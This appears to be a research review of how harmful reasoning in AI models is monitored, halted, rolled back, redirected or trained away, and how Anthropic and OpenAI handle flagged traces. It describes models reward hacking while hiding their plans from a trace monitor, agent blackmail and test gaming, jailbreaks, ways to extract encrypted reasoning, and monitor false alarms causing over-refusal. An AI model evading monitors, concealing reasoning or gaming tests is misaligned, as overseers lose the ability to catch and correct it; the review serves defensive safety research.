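The check on the request may account for some of the improvement, but it doesn't seem essential. In a version that always makes the model think and monitors only the trace, the smallest model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 1.6%.

These are the most direct results on whether closing the block works for harmful requests, and they are encouraging. The 14-billion-parameter model, the one that often kept reasoning in Koh and colleagues' tests, gave no StrongREJECT answers that counted as harmful with the monitor on. It may still have kept reasoning in some of them, since Zhu and colleagues scored the answers for safety but did not count second tokens.

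Their refusal rates are less reliable than their attack success rates. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and "As an", but an answer can contain one of these and still comply with the request. Without the monitor, the smallest model had a refusal rate of 31.3% on StrongREJECT and an attack success rate of 81.5%. These add up to 112.8%, so at least 12.8% of its answers were counted as both refusals and successful attacks.

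The safety results also cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the monitor would stop the model's reasoning on harmless ones. In one published example, a user asked for a plan for a secret agent in a novel to find and disable a bomb at an airport. The monitor stopped the trace as the model was working out where the bomb might be, and the model then refused. Zhu and colleagues present this as a success, but it is arguably a false alarm.

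If the monitor checks every 200 tokens, the model can write perhaps 150 words of a harmful method before the halt, and those words stay in the context when it answers. An operator who closes the thinking block should keep the monitor running on the answer and end the request if the harmful reasoning resumes there.

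## What can be put in place of harmful reasoning?

Closing the thinking block leaves the harmful passage in the context, and the model then answers from it. Software can instead replace or redirect the reasoning, using methods that keep different amounts of the model's text. A fixed refusal replaces all of it. Rollback deletes the latest part and has the model write it again. Inserting a phrase keeps the existing text and adds a few words, while editing the model's hidden states changes no text directly.

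### A fixed refusal

A stock refusal keeps everything the model wrote out of the answer, but it turns every false alarm into an over-refusal. The number of over-refusals this adds depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, paired the fixed refusal "Sorry, I cannot answer your question" with two older filters and tested them on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One filter, Gradient Cuff, reduced harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 48% to 2%. It also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73% to 12%, most likely because it flagged ordinary exam questions and triggered the refusal. The other filter, which looks for text that a language model rates as improbable, did not reduce MMLU accuracy but left harmful answers at 48%. A fixed refusal therefore makes sense only with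 a monitor that almost never raises a false alarm.

### Rollback and regeneration

Rollback deletes the text written shortly before the flag and keeps the rest. In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the software holds the model's latest b tokens in a buffer and shows the user only what came before them. Each time the model adds b/2 tokens, a guard model reads the request and everything written so far, including the buffer. If the guard flags the text, the software deletes the b tokens in the buffer, returns the model's internal state to the point before them and has the model fill the buffer again. It repeats this until the guard passes the text or the attempts run out, and the user notices only a pause.

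A second attempt from the same starting point may repeat the first, so CARE adds a self-critique. It shows the model the request and the model's own flagged text, and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the new buffer, and the model continues from there.

Hu and colleagues tested CARE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. Without intervention, 12.3% of the model's responses to the BeaverTails safety dataset were harmful.

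| What fills the new buffer | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resampling | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| The opening words, then ordinary sampling | 6.1% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Self-criticism without the opening words | 5.8% | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Self-criticism with the opening words | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Quality is the rate at which the responses beat GPT-4o's, as judged by GPT-4o. The wait is 40 tokens for the first buffer plus 40 for each regeneration, so ordinary resampling needed about 0.65 regenerations per response and the full self-critique about 0.43. Resampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses, while the self-critique removed nearly two-thirds with fewer attempts. The exact wording mattered little. Opening with "...wait" instead of the apology gave 4.4%.

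Rolling back further lowered the harmful rate more than retrying more often did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped lowering the rate at about 4.5%. With a single attempt, larger buffers kept lowering it, to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. A short rollback probably leaves the beginning of the harmful passage in place, and the model continues from there.

The experiments also show why it helps to wait for a flag before intervening. Contrastive decoding is an older method that steers a model away from the tokens an uncensored model would prefer. It changes the score l of each possible next token to

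l′ = l − α · l(uncensored)

where α sets the strength. When Hu and colleagues applied this to every token with α = 1, harmful responses fell to 6.6%, but quality collapsed to almost zero. When they applied it only to regenerated buffers, harmful responses fell to 4.6% and quality stayed at 49.6.

A buffer for reasoning traces has to be longer than the guard's detection delay. Stream Qwen3Guard flagged harmful thinking within 128 tokens in only two-thirds of cases, so a 40-token buffer would often have released the start of a harmful method before the guard flagged it. If the application hides the trace, nobody is waiting to read it, so the software can roll back much further. CARE has no published test on a reasoning model.

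### Rejecting a step and inserting a phrase

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, which combines a short rollback with an inserted phrase. It was built for models that reason about images as well as text. Such models can lose much of their safety when they learn to reason. On Hades, a benchmark of attacks that use images, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL.

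SafeThink handles each reasoning step as follows:

1. The model proposes the next step.
2. A guard model, Llama-Guard-3, scores the trace with that step included, on a scale from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the software keeps the step and the model moves on.
4. If the score is below 0, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples three candidates for the next step.

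The phrase is necessary because sampling alone failed. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions of the next step and the software keeps the one that the guard scores as safest. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on three models under Hades attacks, and even with 20 versions the safety score stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two versions were enough to reach it.

The reason is that an attack can make safe next steps extremely rare. If a fraction p of the model's possible next steps is safe, the chance that N samples include at least one is

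1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each sample has a 1% chance of being a safe step, 20 samples include at least one only 18% of the time. If adding a phrase to the context raises that chance to 50%, three samples include at least one 88% of the time. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a small change to the context can help more than many extra samples. They are also consistent with CARE's weak result from ordinary resampling.

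A good phrase should make the next step safe while disturbing the reasoning as little as possible. Ghosal and colleagues write this as choosing the phrase s that minimises

D(π(· | x′, s) ‖ π(· | x′)), subject to P(safe | x′, s) ≥ ρ

Here x′ is the request and the trace so far, π is the model's distribution over next steps, and ρ is the required chance that the next step passes the guard. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the phrase moves the distribution and is zero if the phrase does not change it.

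SafeThink found candidate phrases by giving GPT-4 a set of unsafe traces and asking for corrections of one to five tokens. It then estimated each phrase's chance of producing a safe next step by sampling next steps and counting those that passed. "Wait, think again" left the score below the threshold, so telling the model to reconsider was not enough. Phrases that mentioned safety did much better, and "Wait, think safely" had the highest safety score with a low divergence. SafeThink uses that phrase every time, so it doesn't search for one while the model runs.

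On average, SafeThink reduced attack success from 44.01% to 5.30%. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, barely changed, from 63.51% to 63.46%. ZeroThink and LessThink, which skip or shorten the thinking, reduced attack success only to about 31%. Each attack had three tries and counted as a success if any reply contained harm in the trace or the answer. Results were similar when a Qwen guard replaced Llama-Guard-3.

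Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 samples from JailbreakV-28K, Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, the same four attack benchmarks they used for testing. They held those samples out of the test, but samples from one benchmark share its styles of attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well the phrase would work against an unfamiliar style.

MathVista is also an easy test of side effects. Maths questions should rarely trigger a guard at a threshold of 0, so SafeThink had little reason to intervene. When Ghosal and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.3, SafeThink intervened more often and R1-Onevision's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4%. The nurse's question about false positives on a drug test would be a harder test than the maths questions, because it resembles a harmful request.

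The most useful finding may be that the models needed little intervention. Ghosal and colleagues let SafeThink intervene only in the first m steps of a trace. In three pairings of model and benchmark, attack success fell steeply within three steps, often within two, and allowing later interventions added little. One insertion is not always enough. In a published trace about hiding malicious code in a file, the model responded to the first "Wait, think safely" by treating the request as a metaphor, and declined only after the second.

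These results agree with the resampling experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, in which the first sentence of a distilled model's trace often determined the outcome. But they don't justify switching the monitor off after three steps, because the curves average over attacks on models that usually go wrong early. A trace that turned harmful at the tenth step would go unchecked.

### Where to insert the phrase

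SafeThink inserts its phrase only when a guard flags a step. Other methods insert text into every trace, so the only decision is where to put it.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) starts the reasoning trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", and the model continues from there. Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally refuse fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in XSTest. Adding the sentence raised that rate by about 40 percentage points. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell by less than two points in the two larger models and by more in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer safety instructions led to more refusals of harmful requests but also lowered compliance with harmless ones.

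Inserting the same kind of text in the middle of the trace or near the end was less effective. The paper attributes this to a line of reasoning becoming harder to redirect the longer the model has followed it. Text inside the trace also works better than a reminder in the prompt, possibly because the models attended mostly to their own reasoning and very little to the added prompt text.

ReasoningGuard, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, waits until the model has restated the request and is about to explore it. It locates this moment by looking for an attention sink, a token to which later tokens pay unusually high attention. For each token j in a window of at most 25 tokens, the software computes

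ā(j) = the average of A(i, j) over all attention heads and all later tokens i in the window

where A(i, j) is the attention that token i pays to token j. It inserts the phrase after the token with the highest average. The phrase begins with "Wait", continues with a reminder to act as a responsible AI, and ends by asking "should I even be answering this?" The software then samples several continuations and keeps the one that pays the most attention to the phrase.

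Wang and colleagues compared this position with two simpler ones on the distilled Llama-8B. For AdvBench and SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests), the table lists the figure for traces first and the figure for answers second. For XSTest, it lists two scores for avoiding over-refusal, and higher is better.

| Where the phrase goes | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, SORRY-Bench | XSTest scores |
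|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | 4% / 8% | 12% / 24% | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 30% / 16% | 18% / 45% | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| After the attention sink | 6% / 4% | 4% / 22% | 0.89 / 0.81 |

Waiting until the end of the first sentence let far more harm through, which is further evidence that a delay of a few words can matter. Starting the trace with the phrase was about as safe as the attention rule but caused heavy over-refusal. Thinking Intervention also acts at the start, yet it lost little compliance. The wording most likely explains the difference, because asking whether to answer at all before the model has restated the request prompts a refusal in a way that a statement about being helpful and honest does not. Position and wording therefore need to be tested together.

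A phrase can also remove harmful content from the trace without making the answer safe. Wang and colleagues tested Thinking Intervention and ReasoningGuard against H-CoT, an attack on reasoning models. With Thinking Intervention, none of the distilled Llama's traces on AdvBench were harmful, but 86% of its answers were. With ReasoningGuard, both figures were 2%. Wang and colleagues developed ReasoningGuard, so their comparison may overstate its advantage. Still, the 86% figure is a strong reason to keep checking the answer after any intervention in the trace.

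Precise timing may matter less than the table suggests. Another set of experiments compared three ways of editing traces during generation: replacing certain phrases whenever they appeared, regenerating the text until those phrases were gone, and inserting steering text at random positions about a tenth of a trace apart. The experiments tested three models on five behaviours, including blackmail by an agent and gaming the tests on a task. Random insertion generally worked best, and changing the average gap between insertions made little difference. Replacing phrases worked best only for test gaming. Regeneration had no effect on any of the five behaviours because the model kept rewording the same plan.

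Random insertion beat phrase replacement without needing a detector, which challenges methods that depend on finding the right moment. However, phrase replacement relied on a fixed list of wordings. Of 30 failures on one of the five behaviours, 83% came from wording the list missed, which a guard model or probe might have caught. Random insertion also used its full allowance of text in most traces, while phrase replacement acted only on a match, so some of the advantage may come from repetition. In two of the five tests, the aim was to make the model comply with requests, which may not work the same way as making it refuse.

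Those experiments measured only the behaviour that the text was meant to change. They don't show how a safety reminder every few sentences would affect a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet. Still, random insertion takes so little compute that any timed method should outperform it before an operator adds a monitor. Neither SafeThink nor ReasoningGuard includes it among its main baselines.

### Editing a hidden state

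REACT, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, inserts no text. It changes one hidden state in one layer of the model, at the third token of the trace, and then lets the model write everything else normally:

h′ = h + g · α · δ

Here h is the original hidden state, δ is a direction that makes safe reasoning more likely, and α sets the size of the change. The gate g is 1 if a linear probe on h classifies the request as harmful and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the model runs as it would without REACT.

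To find δ, Zhang and colleagues used 170 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe trace and answer. They started with the average hidden state of the safe examples minus the average of the unsafe ones. They then adjusted δ on 32 of the pairs to make the rest of a safe trace more probable and the rest of an unsafe trace less probable. At half the usual strength, the adjusted δ gave fully safe output on 79.6% of StrongREJECT requests, about 43 percentage points more than the simple difference of averages.

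In the main test, REACT raised the share of StrongREJECT requests with both a safe trace and a safe answer from 29.06% to 82.05% on the distilled Llama-8B. Llama Guard judged the outputs, and a person who labelled 100 pairs of replies found a similar rise, from 33% to 87%. The model still refused about 5% of 500 ordinary, harmless instructions. Without the gate it refused 10.7%, so the gate protects harmless requests. However, those instructions were short and general, and they don't test harmless requests that look harmful.

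The edit turns out to work almost entirely through a single word. Traces from this model usually open with "Okay, so I'm". In 94% of the StrongREJECT cases that Zhang and colleagues could evaluate, the edit changed the word after "so" from "I" to "the", presumably on the way to something like "the user is asking". They then tested the word and the hidden state separately:

| Change | Gain in fully safe outputs, StrongREJECT |
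|---|---|
| Edited hidden state, next word free to change | +50.7 points |
| Next word swapped, hidden state not edited | +49.6 points |
| Edited hidden state, original next word forced | −0.2 points |

Swapping the word accounts for about 98% of the gain. This fits the identity theft example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, where the trace's opening words determined the outcome. It also makes REACT more like inserting a phrase than it first appears. An operator who can insert text but cannot edit hidden states could probably get most of the benefit by changing that word, at least in a model whose traces open so predictably.

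REACT gives the clearest evidence on timing, because Zhang and colleagues applied the same edit at different tokens without changing its strength. The edit added 27 to 55 points when applied between the second and sixth tokens of the trace, but only 8 to 12 between the seventh and ninth. When they forced the trace to start with a neutral phrase such as "First, let me think", the best position moved to the fourth token after that phrase. The best timing therefore depends on how far the model has got into its own opening rather than on the token's number in the trace.

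Zhang and colleagues also compared how a probe's ability to predict harm and the gain from an edit changed over the first few tokens. From the prompt to the fifth token, the probe's AUROC on StrongREJECT rose from 64.8% to 75.0%. From the second to the fifth token, the gain from the edit fell by half. Waiting for better evidence may therefore make a warning more accurate but leave an operator less able to act on it. Any method that waits for a monitor faces this problem, although SafeThink partly avoids it by deleting the flagged step before it intervenes.

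A version of SafeThink adapted to the same model scored about 8 points higher than REACT on StrongREJECT and 6 points higher on a second set of harmful requests, but it made thousands of calls to the guard. Llama Guard both steered SafeThink and judged the results, which gives SafeThink an advantage. Even so, the test is some evidence that "Wait, think safely" works beyond the four benchmarks used to choose it.

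REACT produces large gains only in distilled models. The same kind of edit raised fully safe outputs from 20% to 59% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation and from 10% to 28% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-8B, which is not one of these distillations, already gave safe outputs around 80% of the time, and its best gain on StrongREJECT was about 6 points. REACT also decides only once, at the third token, so it cannot intervene if a request looks harmless and the trace turns harmful later.

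### Training on corrected traces

All the methods described so far have to run every time someone uses the model. SFCoT, for example, truncates or rewrites unsafe thoughts during generation. Chain-of-Guardrail, by Mao and colleagues, instead corrects harmful traces in advance and trains the model on the corrected versions.

They started with 15,000 harmful prompts and had the model write a trace for each. They split every trace into three parts: recognising the risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. A classifier then looked for self-jailbreaking and labelled its type. The corrections take one of two forms.

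In Safety Recomposition, the model keeps the part of its original reasoning where it recognized the risk, and rewrites the analysis and the decision. If the model noted that a request is dangerous but then decided that the user is probably a student, it keeps the first part and draws a safer conclusion from it. The model then trains on the whole corrected trace and a safe answer.

In Safety Backtrack, the model keeps the entire original trace and adds a self-check at the end that identifies the mistake. Training on all of this text would teach the model to imitate the mistake as well as the correction. Mao and colleagues therefore calculate the training loss only on the tokens of the self-check and the answer, a set they call T:

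L = −Σ log P(token t | prompt and all earlier tokens), summed over t in T

The flawed reasoning still serves as context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. For Qwen3-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 38.8% before training, 22.4% after training on the full text, and 8.0% when the loss excluded the flawed reasoning. On PAIR, another set of attacks, it was 59.8% after training on the full text and 26.8% with the restricted loss. A harmful trace followed by a correction is therefore risky training material unless the developer excludes the harmful part from the loss.

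The results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, were strong on both safety and reasoning:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 35.2% | 48.2% | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Safety Backtrack | 8.8% | 14.8% | 77.1% | 61.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 3.2% | 7.3% | 82.1% | 62.4% |

Safety Recomposition looks like the better choice for this model, especially where users can read the trace. Safety Backtrack neither rewards nor penalises the harmful reasoning before the self-check, so a model trained this way may still write out a method before correcting itself. That could be acceptable if the trace stays hidden. Like Safety Recomposition, RAJ-PGA rewrites harmful traces into safe ones and trains on them.

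Training has practical advantages over intervention during generation. It needs no guard model at run time and adds no delay. It also protects open models better, because the safeguard is in the weights and removing it requires retraining or editing them.

The same permanence makes mistakes in training harder to fix. If a monitor stops too many responses to nurses' questions, its operator can change the threshold the same afternoon, but a model that has learned to refuse those questions needs more training. Chain-of-Guardrail's prompts were all harmful, and its tests of usefulness covered maths, science and code, so they don't show whether it made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Training on reasoning traces also brings back the risk that the model learns to hide its thinking.

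## What do AI companies do with flagged reasoning?

Researchers developed most of the methods above on open models, whose traces they can edit freely. Companies that sell access to their own models have made different choices. In early 2025 Anthropic hid flagged reasoning from its Claude models but let the models continue. By late 2026 it was hiding every raw trace, and its classifiers could also end a response partway through. OpenAI now runs a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the agent's work.

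### Hidden but not halted

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed users its raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a classifier checked the trace as the model generated it. When the classifier flagged something, the software encrypted that part, and the user saw a message saying that the rest of the thought process was not available. The model kept reasoning from the full text and then answered.

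Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explains that harmful content in a trace may still help the model reach a harmless answer, which is similar to Kim and Kumar's argument. The company planned to encrypt such content rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high, as with dangerous weapons or child safety.

Applications received the hidden text as a "redacted thinking" block. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for customers using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, says the API decrypted the block when an application sent it back, so that Claude could continue without losing context. The flagged passage could therefore keep influencing the model.

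In a published example, a user asks for code that steals session cookies from a website's visitors. The model decides in its trace that the request is educational, and the encryption starts just as the code is about to appear. The final answer opens with the same sentence whether or not the trace is encrypted. Because encryption covers only the trace, the answer needs a separate check.

Anthropic found less policy-violating content in Claude's traces than in its final answers, the reverse of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Separately from the live classifier, the company had another Claude model look for worrying reasoning in 9,833 conversations. About four of them (0.04%) contained signs of planning something harmful. Every flagged case of rationalising harm came from role-play, so a monitor that halted the model in those cases would have interrupted fiction.

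Anthropic did halt Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one setting, when the model was operating a computer. A classifier stopped it mid-task on detecting a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or pop-up to hijack an agent. Together with extra training, this prevented 88% of the attacks in a set of 176 tasks, up from 74%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Halting makes sense here because encryption only keeps the user from reading harmful text and would not stop an agent from carrying out its plan.

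### Hiding every trace

AWS states that Claude 4 models do not produce redacted blocks. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* suggests this is because these models return a summary of the reasoning, with the full trace encrypted in a separate field, which leaves little reason to encrypt flagged passages separately.

Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, which is the default on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The guide still warns that the API might return redacted blocks, which seems inconsistent with AWS's account. Developers should keep handling these blocks, because dropping one can break a conversation that uses tools.

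Much of the motive for encrypting reasoning is commercial. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts traces to prevent unauthorised distillation. It also admits that users could get round the encryption by editing the conversation before a thinking block, which could lead Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. A determined user could therefore still have read a harmful passage. The API now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

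These restrictions also prevent anyone but Anthropic from using most of the interventions described earlier. Customers can't run a text monitor on a trace that the API never returns, and a summary may leave out the harmful passage. They also can't edit thinking blocks, and since Claude 4.6 the API has rejected requests that supply the opening words of the model's reply, so a business that wants to insert "Wait, think safely" needs an open model.

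Any filter that a customer runs on the returned text can likewise check only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. A filter inside the cloud platform might have access to more, but AWS's guide covers only redaction by Claude's own safety systems, not whether Bedrock's content filters inspect the trace. Customers should confirm this with Amazon before relying on those filters to catch harmful reasoning. With open models such as gpt-oss, developers have the full trace and can filter it themselves.

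### Ending the response

Since Claude 4, Anthropic's streaming classifiers have been able to end a response during generation. In 2025 the application received the text so far and a stop reason of "refusal", with no message from Anthropic to show the user. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a more detailed signal that usually includes a policy category. Three of the categories are cyber harm, biological harm and general harms. The other two, which at least partly protect Anthropic's business, cover help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The application cannot tell from the signal whether the trace or the answer triggered the stop.

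Anthropic warns that harmless cybersecurity, biology and machine learning work can set off the classifiers. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where it measures few false positives, which are biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. It does not charge for these refusals in the cyber and general harms categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there, although the guide gives no rates.

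A stopped request can go to another, sometimes less capable, Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Unlike a redirecting phrase or a rollback, this replaces the model that does the work. A false alarm then does less harm, since a security engineer with a legitimate question may still get an answer. But the API can keep sending the rest of the conversation to the fallback model for about an hour, so one mistaken stop may affect many later replies.

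When the API manages the switch to a fallback model, that model does not receive the first model's reasoning. If the application was streaming the reply to the user, the fallback model continues from the partial answer. Otherwise it starts over. Starting over seems safer when the classifier was right, because it removes the flagged text from the context, which is also the purpose of rollback.

### What an application receives

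An application has to know why the text ended before it can decide what to do with it. These are the main cases for Claude:

| What happened | What the application receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace was flagged | An encrypted block, then an ordinary answer | Keep the block and return it unchanged |
| A classifier stopped the request before any output | No text, stop reason "refusal" | Try another model |
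| A classifier stopped the response partway | Partial text, stop reason "refusal" | Discard the text, then try another model |
| The model itself declined | An ordinary written answer | Show it |
| The response reached its token limit | Partial text or an unfinished tool call, stop reason "max_tokens" | Continue, or retry with a higher limit |

A classifier's refusal is easy to miss because it arrives as a successful response rather than an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that monitoring based on error rates won't detect it, and that batch jobs list refused requests as "succeeded". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the stop reason comes late in the stream, so an application that displays words as they arrive will already have shown the partial answer.

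A coding assistant might save each reply as a file. If a classifier ends a reply after 40 lines and the assistant ignores the stop reason, it saves half a program as if it were finished. Partial advice can be worse, because an answer about a medicine might give the dose but end before the warning about who should not take it.

Anthropic tells developers to repeat a request with a higher token limit if the limit cuts off an agent's tool call. But if a classifier refuses a request, repeating it to the same model usually brings another refusal. Leaving the refused turn in the conversation history also leads to more refusals, so the application has to remove or rephrase that turn, or switch models.

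### OpenAI's monitors

In 2025 OpenAI introduced what it called a safety-focused reasoning monitor for o3 and o4-mini. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes it as a system that detects prompts about chemical and biological threats and has the model withhold advice. OpenAI's testers spent 1,000 hours finding unsafe interactions, and in a simulation the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts. The simulation did not include users who reworded a request after a block, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those cases.

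That block rate is weak evidence about stopping harmful reasoning. It covers only risky prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and CADE's description does not suggest that the monitor read the models' reasoning traces. "Reasoning monitor" can also mean a monitor that reasons before it decides, as ReasoningShield does.

OpenAI's later safeguards use more kinds of evidence. To counter cyber abuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers alongside them, and looks for misuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, which are similar to probes.

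OpenAI also runs a production monitor on agents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor looks for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, such as opening sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes nobody requested. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 encryption, it can pause or terminate the activity, but it targets unauthorised actions rather than harmful text in the trace. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

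### Why companies avoid training on traces

A company that can detect harmful reasoning could train the model to stop producing it, but the model may learn to hide its intentions instead. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat the tests. Its traces often stated the plan to cheat, so a second model, the monitor, could catch it by reading them. The researchers then penalised the model for traces that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its traces no longer revealed the plan.

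A model can avoid a penalty on its trace by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Training can favour the second, in which case the model still cheats and the monitor becomes less useful. This is the main argument against penalising raw traces, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to optimise the traces of its frontier models directly.

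Anthropic notes that training on final answers alone could still indirectly affect the reasoning trace, because habits the model learns for its answers may carry over to its reasoning. It has also suggested, as a more speculative risk, that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they find out during training that people will see them.

### When a stop becomes training data

Halting a model at run time does not change its weights, so it avoids the problem that Baker and colleagues found, but only as long as the record of the halt is not used in later training.

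A company could break that separation without writing a penalty for bad thoughts. Suppose it leaves the monitor running during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If the monitor halts an attempt, the model can't finish the task and receives no reward. The halt then acts as a penalty, giving the model the same incentive to write traces that the monitor won't flag.

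Filtering can have a milder version of this effect. Suppose that 100 logged traces contain a harmful plan, 90 of them openly and 10 in veiled terms, and that the monitor catches 90% of the open ones and 20% of the veiled ones. If the company deletes everything the monitor caught and trains on the rest, 9 open and 8 veiled plans remain. The data contain far fewer harmful plans, but the share of them that are veiled has risen from 10% to 47%. Whether this would teach a model to conceal its plans depends on how much such data it sees, and deleting harmful examples may still be worthwhile. Training on corrected traces, as Chain-of-Guardrail does, puts more direct pressure on the reasoning.

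Using logged stops to recalibrate the monitor, or to train a better one, is safer than training the reasoning model on them. A company could also keep a second monitor entirely out of training and compare the two monitors' alarms. If the first monitor raised fewer alarms after an update but the second did not, the model might have learned to evade the first monitor rather than to reason more safely.

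### Can models control their traces?

A model able to deliberately control its trace could also evade a monitor without having been trained against one. OpenAI tested this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

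The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

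These results supported run-time monitoring when OpenAI published them earlier in 2026, but newer models have made them out of date. Forkast reports controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also uses recurrent depth, a design that makes its traces much less legible than its predecessor's. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor through its chain-of-thought.

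A high score doesn't show that Astra hides harmful plans. Avoiding a word on request is much easier than concealing a plan while still using the trace to work it out, and OpenAI says that its tasks may overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters. But low control over the trace was a reason to trust it, and that reason no longer applies to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the limits of monitoring. A monitor that also checks the agent's actions has a clear advantage for a model like this, because the agent has to issue a command to delete a database, whatever it wrote in its trace.

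## What is degenerate reasoning, and does it carry meaning?

Degenerate reasoning is a reasoning trace that has decayed into loops, strings of unrelated words or other text that a reader cannot follow. Other traces only look broken because the model has switched languages or started to abbreviate. A text monitor needs a trace it can read, but if it stops the model whenever it cannot read the trace, it may stop reasoning that was working.

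### Five kinds of strange text

| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact loop | "So x is 4. Let me check. So x is 4. Let me check. So x is 4. Let me check." |
| Near-repetition | "Maybe the red box is heavier. Perhaps the heavier one is red. It could be that the red box weighs more." |
| Word salad | "Therefore the copper Tuesday lends, fold seven whichever lantern, so acid." |
| Language switch | "The triangles are similar, 所以 the ratio is 3." (所以 means "so".) |
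| Working shorthand | "4 red 6 blue, draw 2, no repl. P(RR) = 4/10 · 3/9 = 2/15. ok" |

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. A loop is easy to read but adds nothing to coverage. Word salad is illegible, while shorthand can do well on both measures for a reader who knows the subject.

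Language switches often carry meaning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that QwQ-32B-Preview switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its responses to maths problems posed in Chinese, but in only 0.6% when the same problems were posed in English. It often switched for a technical term. "Undefined", for example, is a single token and less ambiguous than the Chinese equivalents, which take two.

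When Li and colleagues blocked English words to make the model reason in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Mixing languages therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others, though a bilingual reader can follow the reasoning either way. It became more common during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and did not penalize mixing.

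### Illegible traces before readable answers

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models, using GPT-4o to score how hard their traces were to read. DeepSeek-R1, its relative R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. In one trace about counting chemical products, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Claude models were notably more legible. Harder questions produced less legible traces, and among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible.

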